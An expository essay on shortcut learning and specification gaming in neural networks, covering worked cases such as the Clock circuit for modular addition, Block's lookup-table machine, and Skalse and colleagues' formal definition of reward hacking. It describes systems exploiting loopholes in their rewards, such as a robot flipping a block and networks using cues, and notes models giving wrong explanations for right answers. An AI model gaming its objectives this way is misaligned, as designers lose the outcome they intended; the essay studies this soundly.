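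In a section of the paper's preprint on whether the agent is cheating, the researchers conclude that it did what its training equation specified and stayed within the rules, although people might call the result cheating. The preprint also describes an agent that plays Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The agent outperformed people and had learned to dig a tunnel through the bricks, as good human players do. But after losing a ball with few bricks left, it sometimes kept pushing its paddle against the edge of the screen instead of starting a new ball. It got moving again only because the researchers had made it take a random action 10% of the time. They attributed the problem to too little training on nearly empty screens. Failing in an unfamiliar situation is therefore not enough to show that an agent learned a shortcut, because an agent with a good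 strategy can fail there too.

### Mushrooms and tanks

The mushroom example in Krakovna's list has changed as people have retold it. The fullest account is in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who use simulated evolution. The experiment tested whether neural networks could learn new things without forgetting old ones. In each generation, the researchers randomly chose which objects were food and which were poison, so each network had to learn the difference during its lifetime by eating objects and receiving rewards or punishments. The most successful networks were the most likely to reproduce.

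Some networks did very well with almost no internal connections, and they ignored most of what they could sense. The researchers found that food and poison always alternated. A network could therefore ignore the objects and use its last reward, for example by eating unless it had just been rewarded. If the first object were poison, it would make one mistake and then be right every time. The problem disappeared when the researchers randomized the order, which confirmed that the networks had depended on the alternation.

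The anecdote gives no scores, and the paper it cites, *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, 2015), does not report the shortcut. The paper describes only an experiment with the order already randomised. In that version, each kind of food had its own on-or-off input and two more inputs signalled reward and punishment, so the networks never saw pictures of mushrooms. The story is plausible and clearly explained, but it is about debugging an experiment, and "a classifier that learned nothing from the images" does not quite describe what happened. The 2018 collection lists it under misspecified fitness functions (a fitness function is the score that simulated evolution selects for).

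The evidence for the tank detector story is much weaker. In the usual version, the US Army trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs, but it learned to recognize the weather instead, because the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects many versions of this story, found no original source for it. The versions also contradict each other. In some, the network tells American tanks from Russian ones, and the shortcut it learned may be sunshine, the angle of the shadows, or a difference in how the film was developed. The essay traces the story to a question about what such a network might have learned, which the computer scientist Edward Fredkin probably asked at a conference in the 1960s.

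The essay also corrects a popular story about a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. The network existed, but its makers deliberately trained it badly to see whether people would notice. The X-ray and aeroplane cases are much better documented, so neither story is needed as evidence.

### Transformers that skip the steps

The remaining cases concern algorithmic shortcuts.

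Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied shortcuts in tasks that people would naturally solve one step at a time. An automaton is a machine with a limited number of states, and its current state and the next input determine its next state. For example, a light switch has the states "on" and "off" and the inputs "toggle" and "do nothing". The task is to read a list of inputs and give the state after each one.

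The obvious method is to update the state after each input, so 1,000 inputs take 1,000 steps. A recurrent network works this way, reading its inputs in order and carrying a memory from one step to the next. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, processes all the inputs at once through a fixed number of layers. It usually has far fewer layers than inputs, so it can't use a separate layer for each update.

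There is an easy way round this for the light switch. If the switch is off at the start, it ends up on whenever the number of toggles is odd. One transformer layer can work this out. Its attention mechanism, which combines information from different positions, adds up the toggles, and the rest of the layer determines whether the total is odd or even.

Other automata don't reduce to counting, but a transformer can combine their inputs in pairs. For example, in "toggle, do nothing, toggle, toggle", the first two inputs have the same effect as one toggle, and the last two cancel out. Combining these results gives a single toggle, so four inputs take two rounds. Eight inputs take three rounds, and 1,000 take ten. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can handle any finite-state automaton this way, using a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs. They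 also proved that for a large class of automata, the number of layers need not grow at all.

Liu and colleagues call such a solution a shortcut if the number of layers grows more slowly than the number of inputs. The definition used by Geirhos and colleagues depends instead on whether the network fails. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, a network must give the right state for every list of a given length. A network that memorised every possible list would qualify, although for 20 presses of a switch that is already more than a million lists. They exclude such networks by limiting the width.

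They then trained shallow transformers on many automata and found that ordinary training produces shortcut solutions. These learned solutions were less reliable than the ones in the proofs. They generalised poorly out of distribution, including to list lengths not used in training, and did worse than recurrent networks when the training data gave only limited information about the states.

The light switch example illustrates one plausible reason. A network trained on lists of up to 20 inputs never had to learn whether 25 is odd or even, whereas a network that updates the state each time does the same thing at step 25 as at step 5. Liu and colleagues steered transformers towards this step-by-step method by training them to write down the intermediate states and to attend mostly to the recent ones.

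The proofs therefore show that a correct shortcut exists, but not that a trained network has found it. Even if a transformer gets every list of 20 right, it may not have found that shortcut.

### Addition on a circle

Researchers have worked out almost the entire computation for one task, modular addition. This means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, as with hours on a clock. On a five-hour clock numbered 0 to 4, 3 + 4 gives 2, because 7 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 2.

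Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. A person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. The network instead turns each number into an angle and adds the angles.

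The five-hour clock is small enough to follow by hand. Each hour is 72 degrees, so 3 becomes 216 degrees and 4 becomes 288 degrees. The network does not store the angles themselves. It stores the cosine and sine of each one, which are the horizontal and vertical positions of a point on a circle:

3 → (−0.81, −0.59)

4 → (0.31, −0.95)

Next it has to find the point for the sum of the two angles. Two identities from school trigonometry give this point using only multiplication and addition:

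cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B* = −0.25 − 0.56 = −0.81

sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B* = −0.18 + 0.77 = 0.59

The point (−0.81, 0.59) is at 144 degrees, which is hour 2. Going all the way round the circle brings you back to the same place, so there is no need to calculate the remainder separately.

The network still has to turn this point into an answer. It gives each candidate answer a score, the cosine of the angle between the point and that candidate's own position on the circle. The score is 1 if they coincide and lower if they don't. But the candidates next to the right one also score fairly well, so the network repeats the whole calculation at other frequencies, which means giving each hour a larger angle. At frequency 2, each hour is 144 degrees. It then adds up the scores:

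| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

The right answer scores highly at every frequency, while a wrong answer that scores highly at one frequency scores badly at another. Using several frequencies matters much more with 113 numbers, because at frequency 1 an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

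### How the researchers confirmed the circuit

Researchers could easily see a pattern like this in a network that works some other way, so Nanda and colleagues looked for several kinds of evidence. First, they found that the numbers representing the inputs rose and fell in regular waves. Almost all of this variation came from six frequencies, and only five of them mattered later in the network.

They then checked the intermediate steps. The theory predicts that the network's hidden units contain the cosine and sine of the summed angle at each of the five frequencies. The researchers read these ten quantities out of the hidden units, and the predicted formula explained over 93% of the variation in each. They also replaced the network's final scores with those the formula predicts. If the network had relied on something else, its loss on unseen pairs should have risen, but it fell from 2.4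 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

Finally, they removed parts of the computation. Without the five frequencies, the network did no better than chance. Removing all the other frequencies slightly improved its performance.

The same training run first produced a much worse mechanism, memorisation. The network soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low. It got nearly all of those right only after around 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the circle method had been growing gradually alongside the memorised answers. Accuracy on the other pairs jumped when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed what was left of the memorisation. Without such a penalty, they saw no grokking.

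The finished network passed a test that covered every pair it had not trained on. No other inputs remain to try, so the circle method has no out-of-distribution failure on this task and differs from ordinary addition only in how it computes the answer.

### Two circuits for the same sum

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the method above the Clock and describes a second one, the Pizza, that other networks use for modular addition. The Pizza also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between the two being added instead of multiplying cosines and sines.

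On the five-hour clock, the pairs 3 and 4, 2 and 0, and 1 and 1 all have the answer 2. Their halfway points are 0.81, 0.31 and 1 from the centre, and the first is on the opposite side of the centre from the other two, but all three lie on one straight line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, like a cut across a pizza, so the network can find the answer by identifying the line that the halfway point is on. The line is hard to identify when the point is close to the centre, and the network needs several frequencies to compensate.

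Both methods can give the right answer for every pair, so accuracy alone can't distinguish them, but the network's scores for the possible answers can. At a given frequency, how strongly the network favours the right answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are if it uses the Pizza, but not if it uses the Clock.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can produce a qualitatively different mechanism, and that simple networks without attention use many more frequencies than transformers do. With a modulus of 113, these simple networks would use 56 frequencies, compared with three to eight in the transformers that Nanda and colleagues analysed. The paper still argues that all these circuits implement one abstract algorithm. Whether two networks use the same method therefore depends on how detailed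 the description of the method is.

The circle seems to be a robust finding. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that recurrent networks also use a small number of frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds frequencies of this kind in networks with two fully connected layers and explains how they emerge from random starting weights. But these are all small networks that only add, so we can't infer much from them about how a large language model does arithmetic.

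### Rules of thumb and missing maps

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that language models relied on many simple units to do arithmetic, rather than the school method or a memorised table of sums. Each unit responds to a pattern, such as one of the numbers falling in a certain range, and favours answers that fit it. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

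Suppose a model has to add 47 and 38. One rule of thumb might favour answers between 80 and 90, and another might favour answers that end in 5. Neither rule is enough to find the sum on its own, but only 85 satisfies both. A collection of such rules can get most ordinary sums right but still go wrong when the rules don't single out one answer. The circle method, by contrast, works for every pair of numbers for the same reason.

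Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York City. The models nearly always suggested turns that a driver could make, but the map that the researchers reconstructed from their answers contained streets that don't exist. The models also did much worse when the researchers forced them to take detours. The intended solution was a consistent map, and the shortcut that the models learned instead failed when routes no longer looked like those in training.

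Some of the same researchers later trained a transformer to predict the paths of planets (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025). It predicted the paths well, but when they adapted it to predict the forces acting on the planets, those forces did not follow Newton's law of gravity. A model can evidently predict a planet's path without having learned the law that people use to explain it.

Both studies use a model's behaviour to infer what it lacks. The behaviour is good evidence that the model did not learn the expected structure in a form it could apply to new problems, but weaker evidence about what the model computes instead. Finding that out would take the sort of analysis that Nanda and colleagues did.

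### What the tests can establish

Standard validation methods miss Clever Hans effects, as *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* points out, so researchers need other tests.

In behavioural tests, researchers change the input and check whether the output changes. If they paste a source tag onto a picture of a Ferrari and the answer changes, the tag must be responsible, because nothing else in the picture is different. Testing on scans from another hospital is closer to how people would use the system, but it changes many things at once, so a drop in accuracy doesn't identify the cause. Neither kind of test can distinguish between two computations that give identical outputs. Behavioural tests also depend on somebody thinking of the right change to make. Heatmaps can suggest what to change, though they don't prove much by themselves.

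Probing tests whether a network's internal activity contains particular information. Researchers usually train a small second model, called a probe, to predict some property from that activity, such as which hospital took an X-ray. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it, just as the X-rays contained the hospital's identity whether or not the pneumonia classifier relied on it. If the probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that the probe is too simple to detect.

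Ablation removes or replaces part of a network and measures the effect. Unlike probing, it can show that the network depends on that part. But damaging a network may disrupt it for reasons unrelated to the part's normal function. Nanda and colleagues had a good control for this, since removing most of the other frequencies did no harm. An ablation can also miss a part that matters if another part takes over its function.

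Retraining a network on altered data shows what made it learn the shortcut. The five training sets of X-rays are the clearest example. Retraining large models is expensive, and it requires control over the training data, which outside researchers often don't have.

The table lists the cases by what happened, or would be likely to happen, when conditions changed.

| Case | What the system used or did | Main evidence | When conditions change |
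|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia in X-rays (Zech and colleagues) | The hospital that took the scan | Retraining with different disease rates | Fails at other hospitals |
| Horses (Lapuschkin and colleagues); not a neural network | A source tag | Heatmaps, then adding and removing the tag | Fails when the tag is missing or misplaced |
| Aeroplanes (Lapuschkin and colleagues) | Blue padding at the edges | Grouped heatmaps, then changing the padding | Output changes strongly with the padding |
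| Pinball (Lapuschkin and colleagues) | Nudged the table and ignored the flippers | Heatmaps and watching it play | Works in the training game; would probably fail if nudging were limited |
| Food and poison (*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*) | The alternating order | Inspecting the networks, then randomising the order | Fails in random order; no scores published |
| Automata (Liu and colleagues) | Combined the inputs in a few layers | Proofs and training experiments | Exact in theory; learned versions fail on new lengths |
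| Modular addition, Clock (Nanda and colleagues) | Added angles on a circle | Reading out the steps, and ablation | No failure found; differs only internally |
| Modular addition, Pizza (Zhong and colleagues) | Found the halfway point on a circle | Analysis of the circuit and its output scores | Can be right for every pair; differs internally |
| Arithmetic in language models (Nikankin and colleagues) | Combined many rules of thumb | Analysis of individual units | Can fail where the rules don't single out an answer |
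| Taxi routes (Vafa and colleagues) | Predicted turns without a consistent map | Reconstructing the map, and detours | Does much worse on detours |
| Planets (Vafa and colleagues) | Predicted paths without Newton's law | Adapting the model to predict forces | Good on paths, wrong on forces |

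## Is an unintended mechanism a failure when the answers are right?

A network can learn to add numbers by turning them into angles. Nobody planned this method, but it has no known errors. Whether it counts as a failure depends on what the designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as missing the intended outcome, so an unplanned method isn't enough on its own. But designers may also want a particular method, or an outcome that holds in conditions the training never covered, so the same network can succeed by one standard and fail by another.

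### A flipped block and a move on the fifth line

The Lego robot was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over instead of stacking it on the blue one. Krakovna and colleagues explain that to rule this out, the reward would also have to require that the red block's top face be above its bottom face and that its bottom face line up with the top of the blue block.

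AlphaGo played move 37 in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, includes recollections of the move from two people who worked on AlphaGo. David Silver explains that it was a "shoulder hit", which Go players learn to make only on the third or fourth line of the board. AlphaGo made it on the fifth, and some players thought the operator had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot remembers spending the next hour or two with colleagues trying to work out the plan behind it. AlphaGo won the game, and people have since adopted the idea in their own play.

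These cases differ in whether the designers got what they wanted. AlphaGo won, as its designers intended, but the robot's flip didn't produce the stack its designers wanted. Surprise can't explain the difference, since the Go move probably surprised people more than the flip did. If AlphaGo's designers had wanted a program that plays like a human professional, for people to practise against, Move 37 would have been a fault.

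Krakovna and colleagues describe two perspectives on unexpected solutions. People developing reinforcement learning algorithms want an agent that achieves whatever objective it gets. When they test this on Atari games, they don't mind if the agent scores through a loophole, and even consider it a good sign because it shows that the algorithm is ingenious. The same ingenuity is a problem for people who want the agent to stack blocks, and the remedy is to design the task better.

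These perspectives are compatible, because an algorithm can work well on a badly designed task. Training successfully lowered the star classifier's loss, for example, but the classifier failed as a way to recognise stars. A better algorithm may even produce a worse outcome, because it can find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss.

Dharna and colleagues define reward hacking as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. Taken literally, this would include Move 37, which nobody intended and which helped AlphaGo win. They clearly don't want to include it, since they present the move as a triumph. "Unintended" can mean either that nobody planned something or that the designers would object to it, and only the second meaning excludes Move 37.

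Some strategies are harder to judge. Diplodocus, an agent from Meta, played a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players can't talk to each other. As Germany, it built a navy and left its western border weak. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, found this extremely effective, because most people playing France didn't see a naval Germany as a threat and so didn't attack. The strategy is a success if the aim was good results against those opponents, but it might not be if the aim was good results against anyone, including a France that had learned to attack.

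### Three ways to get the right answers

The simplest case is a network that gives the intended output for every input but computes it by an unintended method, as the angle-adding network does. Its designers got correct sums, so they could complain only if they had also wanted the network to learn ordinary addition and subtraction.

A network can also match the intended rule on the training data and depart from it elsewhere, as the star classifier did. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) describes networks trained to accept or reject strings of opening and closing brackets. Two rules fitted all the training data. One accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The other also requires proper nesting, so the closing brackets must never outnumber the opening ones when the string is read from the left.

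| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Kind of string in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | accept | accept | yes |
|) | reject | reject | yes |
|)( | accept | reject | no |

A network that counts brackets is fine for anyone who will only give it strings like the first two. But a programmer checking the brackets in computer code needs a network that follows the nesting rule. The counting network would give that programmer wrong answers, despite its perfect training accuracy.

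In other cases, somebody cares how the right answers are reached. Krakovna and colleagues mention a student who gets every homework answer right by copying from another student. They count this as exploiting a loophole because the teacher wanted the student to learn the material. Geirhos and colleagues give a similar example, in which Bob memorises a chapter on Hannibal the night before a multiple-choice exam and does better than Alice, who tried to understand it.

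The same applies to proofs, explanations and scientific models. A student who correctly writes "true" under a theorem has not proved it. If a network adds using angles but explains that it carried the one, its sum is right and its explanation is wrong. The transformer that predicted the paths of planets without learning Newton's law is accurate enough to point a telescope, but it can't help someone who hoped to learn the law from it. Rewarding a language model only for its final answers during training can also cause this kind of failure.

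Calling these missed outcomes stretches "outcome" to include the method. That is reasonable when someone really wanted the method, as the teacher did. But if every preference about methods became part of the outcome, the definition of specification gaming would cover any method that people disliked.

### Block's list-searching machine

Some people think a mechanism can matter even if it never leads to a wrong answer. In a well-known paper, *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argues that two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation even though only one of them is intelligent, meaning capable of thought or reason at all. He was arguing against the view that a machine is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone types. That view grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and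 a machine and tries to tell which is which.

Block imagines a machine that passes the test by searching a list. English has a finite number of words, so only a finite number of conversations can fit into an hour of typing. Programmers list all the ones in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps by deciding what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and types its next sentence.

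The machine responds sensibly for the full hour, yet Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because it only looks up replies that the programmers thought of.

Nobody could build this machine in practice. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, the number of possible conversations is

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that his argument only needs the machine to be logically possible, because the view he is attacking is about what intelligence is.

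Block doesn't think that every unfamiliar mechanism counts against a system. Suppose we met Martians who talked, traded and made films as we do, then discovered that their minds processed information very differently. Block says it would be chauvinism to conclude that they weren't intelligent. He claims only that some kinds of processing, such as searching a list, are too simple to count as intelligence. The angle-adding network is more like a Martian than like the list-searching machine. A network that had memorised all 12,769 sums would be more like the machine, even though it would give the same answers.

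One reply is that a purely internal difference harms nobody. If two systems would diagnose every possible patient identically, no patient has a reason to prefer one. Block quotes a related view from the philosopher Michael Dummett, who thought that a robot that behaved like a speaker in the relevant ways would deserve as much credit for knowing a language as a human, even if its mechanisms were entirely different. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a direct reply to Block, argues that Block's machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour rather than its processing.

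Even if Block is right about intelligence, his machine doesn't necessarily fail at its job. It would be a good companion for an hour, but it would fail someone who wanted to create a thinking machine or who took its replies as evidence that they had created one.

In Block's example, Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves onto the other's board. The grandmasters are in effect playing each other, so Jones can't lose both games, and every move he makes is of grandmaster standard. The moves are good, but they aren't evidence of Jones's ability. Geirhos and colleagues make the same point about benchmarks. A lookup table could reproduce a dataset's labels, but researchers use the dataset to measure an ability.

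### Predicting what happens next

The "harms nobody" reply depends on the two systems agreeing on every possible input. Agreement is easy to check for 12,769 sums but impossible to check for X-rays or conversations. People normally see a system's answers to some inputs and have to guess its answers to the rest, and knowing the mechanism can help them guess.

Block's machine illustrates this, because its programmers have to know in advance how long the conversation will last. Block points out that they could prepare it for any fixed length, and that people can't talk forever either. Still, a judge 50 minutes into a chat with the one-hour version might have no reason to expect trouble, while somebody who knew about the list could predict that it would soon run out of replies.

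Li and colleagues tested whether examining a network's internals can help predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. They trained 270 small transformers on the bracket task, varying their size, training settings and random seeds. All reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the kind they were trained on. On strings where the two rules disagree, some networks followed the counting rule and others followed the nesting rule.

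A small group of networks did neither and accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. They can't have used that rule on familiar strings, because they would have wrongly accepted half of the strings they should reject. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks picked up the rule early in training and later learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. If so, a network's answers to familiar inputs may not even show which rules it still contains.

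The researchers then looked at the networks' attention on familiar strings only. In some networks, attention separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from the rest. These networks were more likely to follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings.

Li and colleagues tested whether the networks used the pattern to check the nesting by forcing them to pay equal attention to all earlier positions. This made networks with one version of the pattern worse at following the nesting rule, but it made networks with another version better. The second version had therefore been interfering with the nesting rule, even though its presence predicted that a network had learned the rule.

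A part of a network can therefore help predict its behaviour without causing it. That makes looking inside useful, but finding a part that looks right isn't enough reason to approve a network. The researchers could also compare hundreds of similar networks, and they knew which two rules to look for. People studying a large language model don't have these advantages.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models. To predict whether a model will answer an unfamiliar input correctly, its method identifies the mechanism the model uses to solve a familiar task correctly, then checks whether the model uses the same mechanism on the new input. Li and colleagues report that, in that work, features with a causal role predicted errors better than features without one. But *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form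 of Evaluation* (2026) describes detecting failures of generalisation as a significant challenge for interpretability.

When designers can't test every input, they have a practical reason to care about the mechanism, because knowing it helps them predict how the network will handle the inputs they haven't tested. This gives them no reason to object to the angle-adding network, since they can check every answer. They might have a reason if they planned to adapt it to another task, since researchers only found that the planet model hadn't learned the law when they had it predict forces.

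### Can designers decide afterwards what they intended?

If the intended solution is in the eye of the beholder, as Geirhos and colleagues concede, the verdict depends on who is judging. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, show how much researchers' standards vary. They looked at why 287 papers considered a correlation spurious, and many papers gave more than one reason:

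| A model should use correlations that... | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| generalise to unseen data | 44% |
| are relevant to the task | 36% |
| are not socially or ethically harmful | 28% |
| a human would use for the same task | 18% |

Only 4% used a causal definition, although in statistics a spurious correlation is one that isn't causal. The pneumonia classifier that relied on hospital identity fails all four standards in the table. The angle-adding network fails only the last one, since it uses the right inputs, gives correct answers for all of them and harms no one.

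Some researchers want models to be human-like in their mechanisms as well as their answers. Bell and Wang object that nobody understands human thinking well enough to say which mechanisms would qualify. Geirhos and colleagues add that copying the human rule isn't always the goal, because in medicine, for example, people may want a system that does better than doctors.

A more serious worry is that people could decide what a network was meant to do after seeing it fail. According to Bell and Wang, researchers usually investigate spurious correlations only after a test has exposed a failure, and they rarely specify the conditions in which a model should work. Since no model works in all conditions, a critic could call any network a failure by choosing a condition in which it fails and claiming that the designers had always intended it to work there.

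Expectations that designers didn't write down should count too. Krakovna and colleagues point out that designers often rely on assumptions that never occurred to them. Someone building a cow classifier probably wouldn't specify that it should recognize cows on beaches, but would still be right to complain if it didn't.

An expectation can reasonably count as part of the intended outcome if the designers would have agreed to it before training, even if nobody stated it until something went wrong. Designers would surely have agreed that a cow on a beach should still be labeled a cow, and that a pneumonia detector should work at other hospitals. The robot's designers would have rejected the flipped block, while AlphaGo's designers would have accepted a winning move that looked like a mistake.

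In other cases the question has no clear answer. The designers may not have considered whether a classifier trained on photographs should recognise drawings, or whether one trained on street scenes from one city should work in another city or on another continent. If they had no view, a failure there may show a limit of the network, but not that it missed what they intended. The designers and the users may also disagree. A researcher may want only a good benchmark score from an X-ray classifier that a hospital wants to use on patients.

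It is safer to decide what the intended solution is before testing, because people are bad at remembering what they would have said before they saw the results. Geirhos and colleagues recommend that every out-of-distribution test have a well-defined intended solution. White noise is out of distribution for a network trained on photographs, but it doesn't meet this requirement because no answer would be correct.

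Even when the designers' intention is clear, behavior that violates it is specification gaming only if it also satisfies the literal specification. The Breakout agent disappointed its designers when it got stuck, but getting stuck earned it no points.

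## Do the formal definitions of reward hacking cover shortcuts?

Formal definitions of reward hacking assume that someone has already expressed the designers' intention as a second score, which can be compared with the score that training optimises. With verbal definitions, people are left to argue about what the designers intended. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), which also circulated with "Reward Gaming" in its title, gave the first formal definition.

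### When two rewards disagree

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. An environment consists of the possible situations, the available actions, the chances of starting in each situation, and the way one situation leads to the next. A policy's return is the total reward it can expect to collect, usually with later rewards counting for less. Write *J*₁(*π*) and *J*₂(*π*) for the returns of a policy *π* under two reward functions. The two reward functions are hackable over a set of policies if the set contains some *π* and *π*′ for which

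*J*₁(*π*′) > *J*₁(*π*) and *J*₂(*π*′) < *J*₂(*π*)

If the first reward is the proxy and the second is what the designers want, switching from *π* to *π*′ looks like an improvement by the proxy but gives the designers less of what they want. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at one point. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer, so the robot's reward is hackable relative to the owner's. If it counts the attic and the bedroom, it isn't hackable. The robot can then gain a point only by cleaning one more of those two rooms, and the most it can neglect in exchange is the kitchen, which is worth the same to the owner. A reward can therefore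 omit something the owner values without being hackable.

That changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. On average, it earns 0.9 points under the proxy and 1.9 under the owner's true reward. Another policy always cleans only the attic, which earns 1 point under both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward by 0.1 and lowers the true reward by 0.9.

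Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Over the set of all policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one gives every policy the same return. This still holds when considering only policies that come close to the maximum proxy return, or only policies that are almost deterministic.

For a finite list of policies, however, they found that any reward function has another that ranks the policies differently and is still unhackable, for example because it treats two policies as equal where the first does not. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that this result fails in a degenerate case where the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each situation) all lie on one straight line.

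Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because it counts behaviour that training would almost certainly never find. Their example is that an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change. A proxy is hackable if some change of policy would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward, whether or not training would make that change.

### Accuracy as a reward

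A classifier fits this framework quite easily. Each image is a situation, each label is an action, and a correct label earns one point. Everything is over after one step, so the return is simply the accuracy. Let the proxy be accuracy on the training distribution and the true reward be accuracy in deployment. Now compare a rule that uses shape with a rule that uses some cue:

| Switch | Training accuracy | Deployment accuracy | Is the switch a hack? |
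|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect shape rule to cue rule | 100% to 100% | 100% to 50% | No |
| Imperfect shape rule to cue rule | 99% to 100% | 99% to 50% | Yes |
| Weaker shape rule to weaker cue rule | 90% to 95% | 90% to 50% | Yes |

The first row resembles the star task. The switch halves deployment accuracy but gains nothing on the proxy, so it isn't a hack. In the second row, the cue rule is the same and only the alternative is slightly worse. So the definition doesn't determine whether the cue rule by itself is a hack. It applies to two rewards and a set of policies, and someone has to choose which policies go into the set. Networks that recognise shapes in real photographs usually make a few mistakes, so the second row is probably more realistic.

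In the third row, the shortcut gets a higher proxy score than the intended solution. This happened with the coloured digits, where colour predicted the training labels better than the digits' shapes did. This case is the closest classifier equivalent of the boat, which earned more points by circling than by racing.

Ties become rarer if the proxy is the loss instead of accuracy, though the "action" in the definition would then have to be the probability that the model outputs. In the model with two weights, training for 100 steps gave a loss of 0.002 and a deployment accuracy of 50%. A model that used only shape, with a margin of 5, would have a loss of 0.007 and a deployment accuracy of 100%. Switching from that model to the trained one would be a hack, because it would improve the loss but reduce deployment accuracy. But a shape-only model with a margin of 7 would have a loss of 0.001,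 so switching from the trained model to that one would improve both scores.

The definition also covers changes that people wouldn't normally call shortcuts. For example, a classifier might be trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs and deployed where 60% of the animals are cats. One version gets 90% of cats and 80% of dogs right, so its accuracy is 85% in training and 86% in deployment. Another gets 80% of cats and 91% of dogs right, so its accuracy is 85.5% in training and 84.4% in deployment. Switching from the first to the second counts as a hack because it raises training accuracy and lowers deployment accuracy, even though both versions recognise the animals fairly well and neither uses a suspicious cue. Overfitting can also qualify, if a network that memorised its training images replaces one that made a few mistakes on them but worked better on new images.

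Unintended computations, by contrast, don't count as reward hacking under the formal definitions when they produce the same outputs as the intended ones. Skalse and colleagues define a policy by the actions it takes in each situation, so two networks that compute the same function are the same policy. The network that adds numbers by turning them into angles therefore gets the same reward as one that uses ordinary addition, as long as the reward depends only on their answers. Designers could distinguish the two by rewarding something else, such as speed or a truthful explanation, but that would be a different reward function.

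### One environment, two sets of images

The table of accuracies leaves out a step, because the star task as it stands doesn't fit the definition by Skalse and colleagues. They compare two rewards in one environment, which includes the probability of starting in each situation. The star task has one reward, a point for the right label, and two distributions of images.

The example can be made to fit the definition by pooling the images. Suppose half the pool shows shapes in the corners used for training and half shows them in the other corners. The proxy reward gives two points for each right answer on the first half and none on the second, so its average over the pool is the training accuracy. The true reward gives one point for every right answer, so its average is the accuracy in a deployment where both halves are equally common. A network that classifies by location gets every image in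 the first half right and every image in the second half wrong, so it averages 1 on the proxy reward and 0.5 on the true reward.

After pooling, the training reward omits half the images, much as the robot's reward omitted the kitchen. The change of distribution now counts as a misspecified reward, but only because we rewrote the problem that way. The training images had no stars in the top left, and nobody designed a reward to ignore them. Someone who regards shortcuts as failures of generalisation could therefore accept the arithmetic and still object to the pooling.

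Dharna and colleagues face a similar difficulty in their non-mathematical account. They divide reward hacking into cases where the reward is flawed and cases where the learning environment has too few constraints. They concede that the boundary is fuzzy, because the reward and the environment together specify the task. If a fixed set of images counts as a learning environment, the star classifier belongs in the second group.

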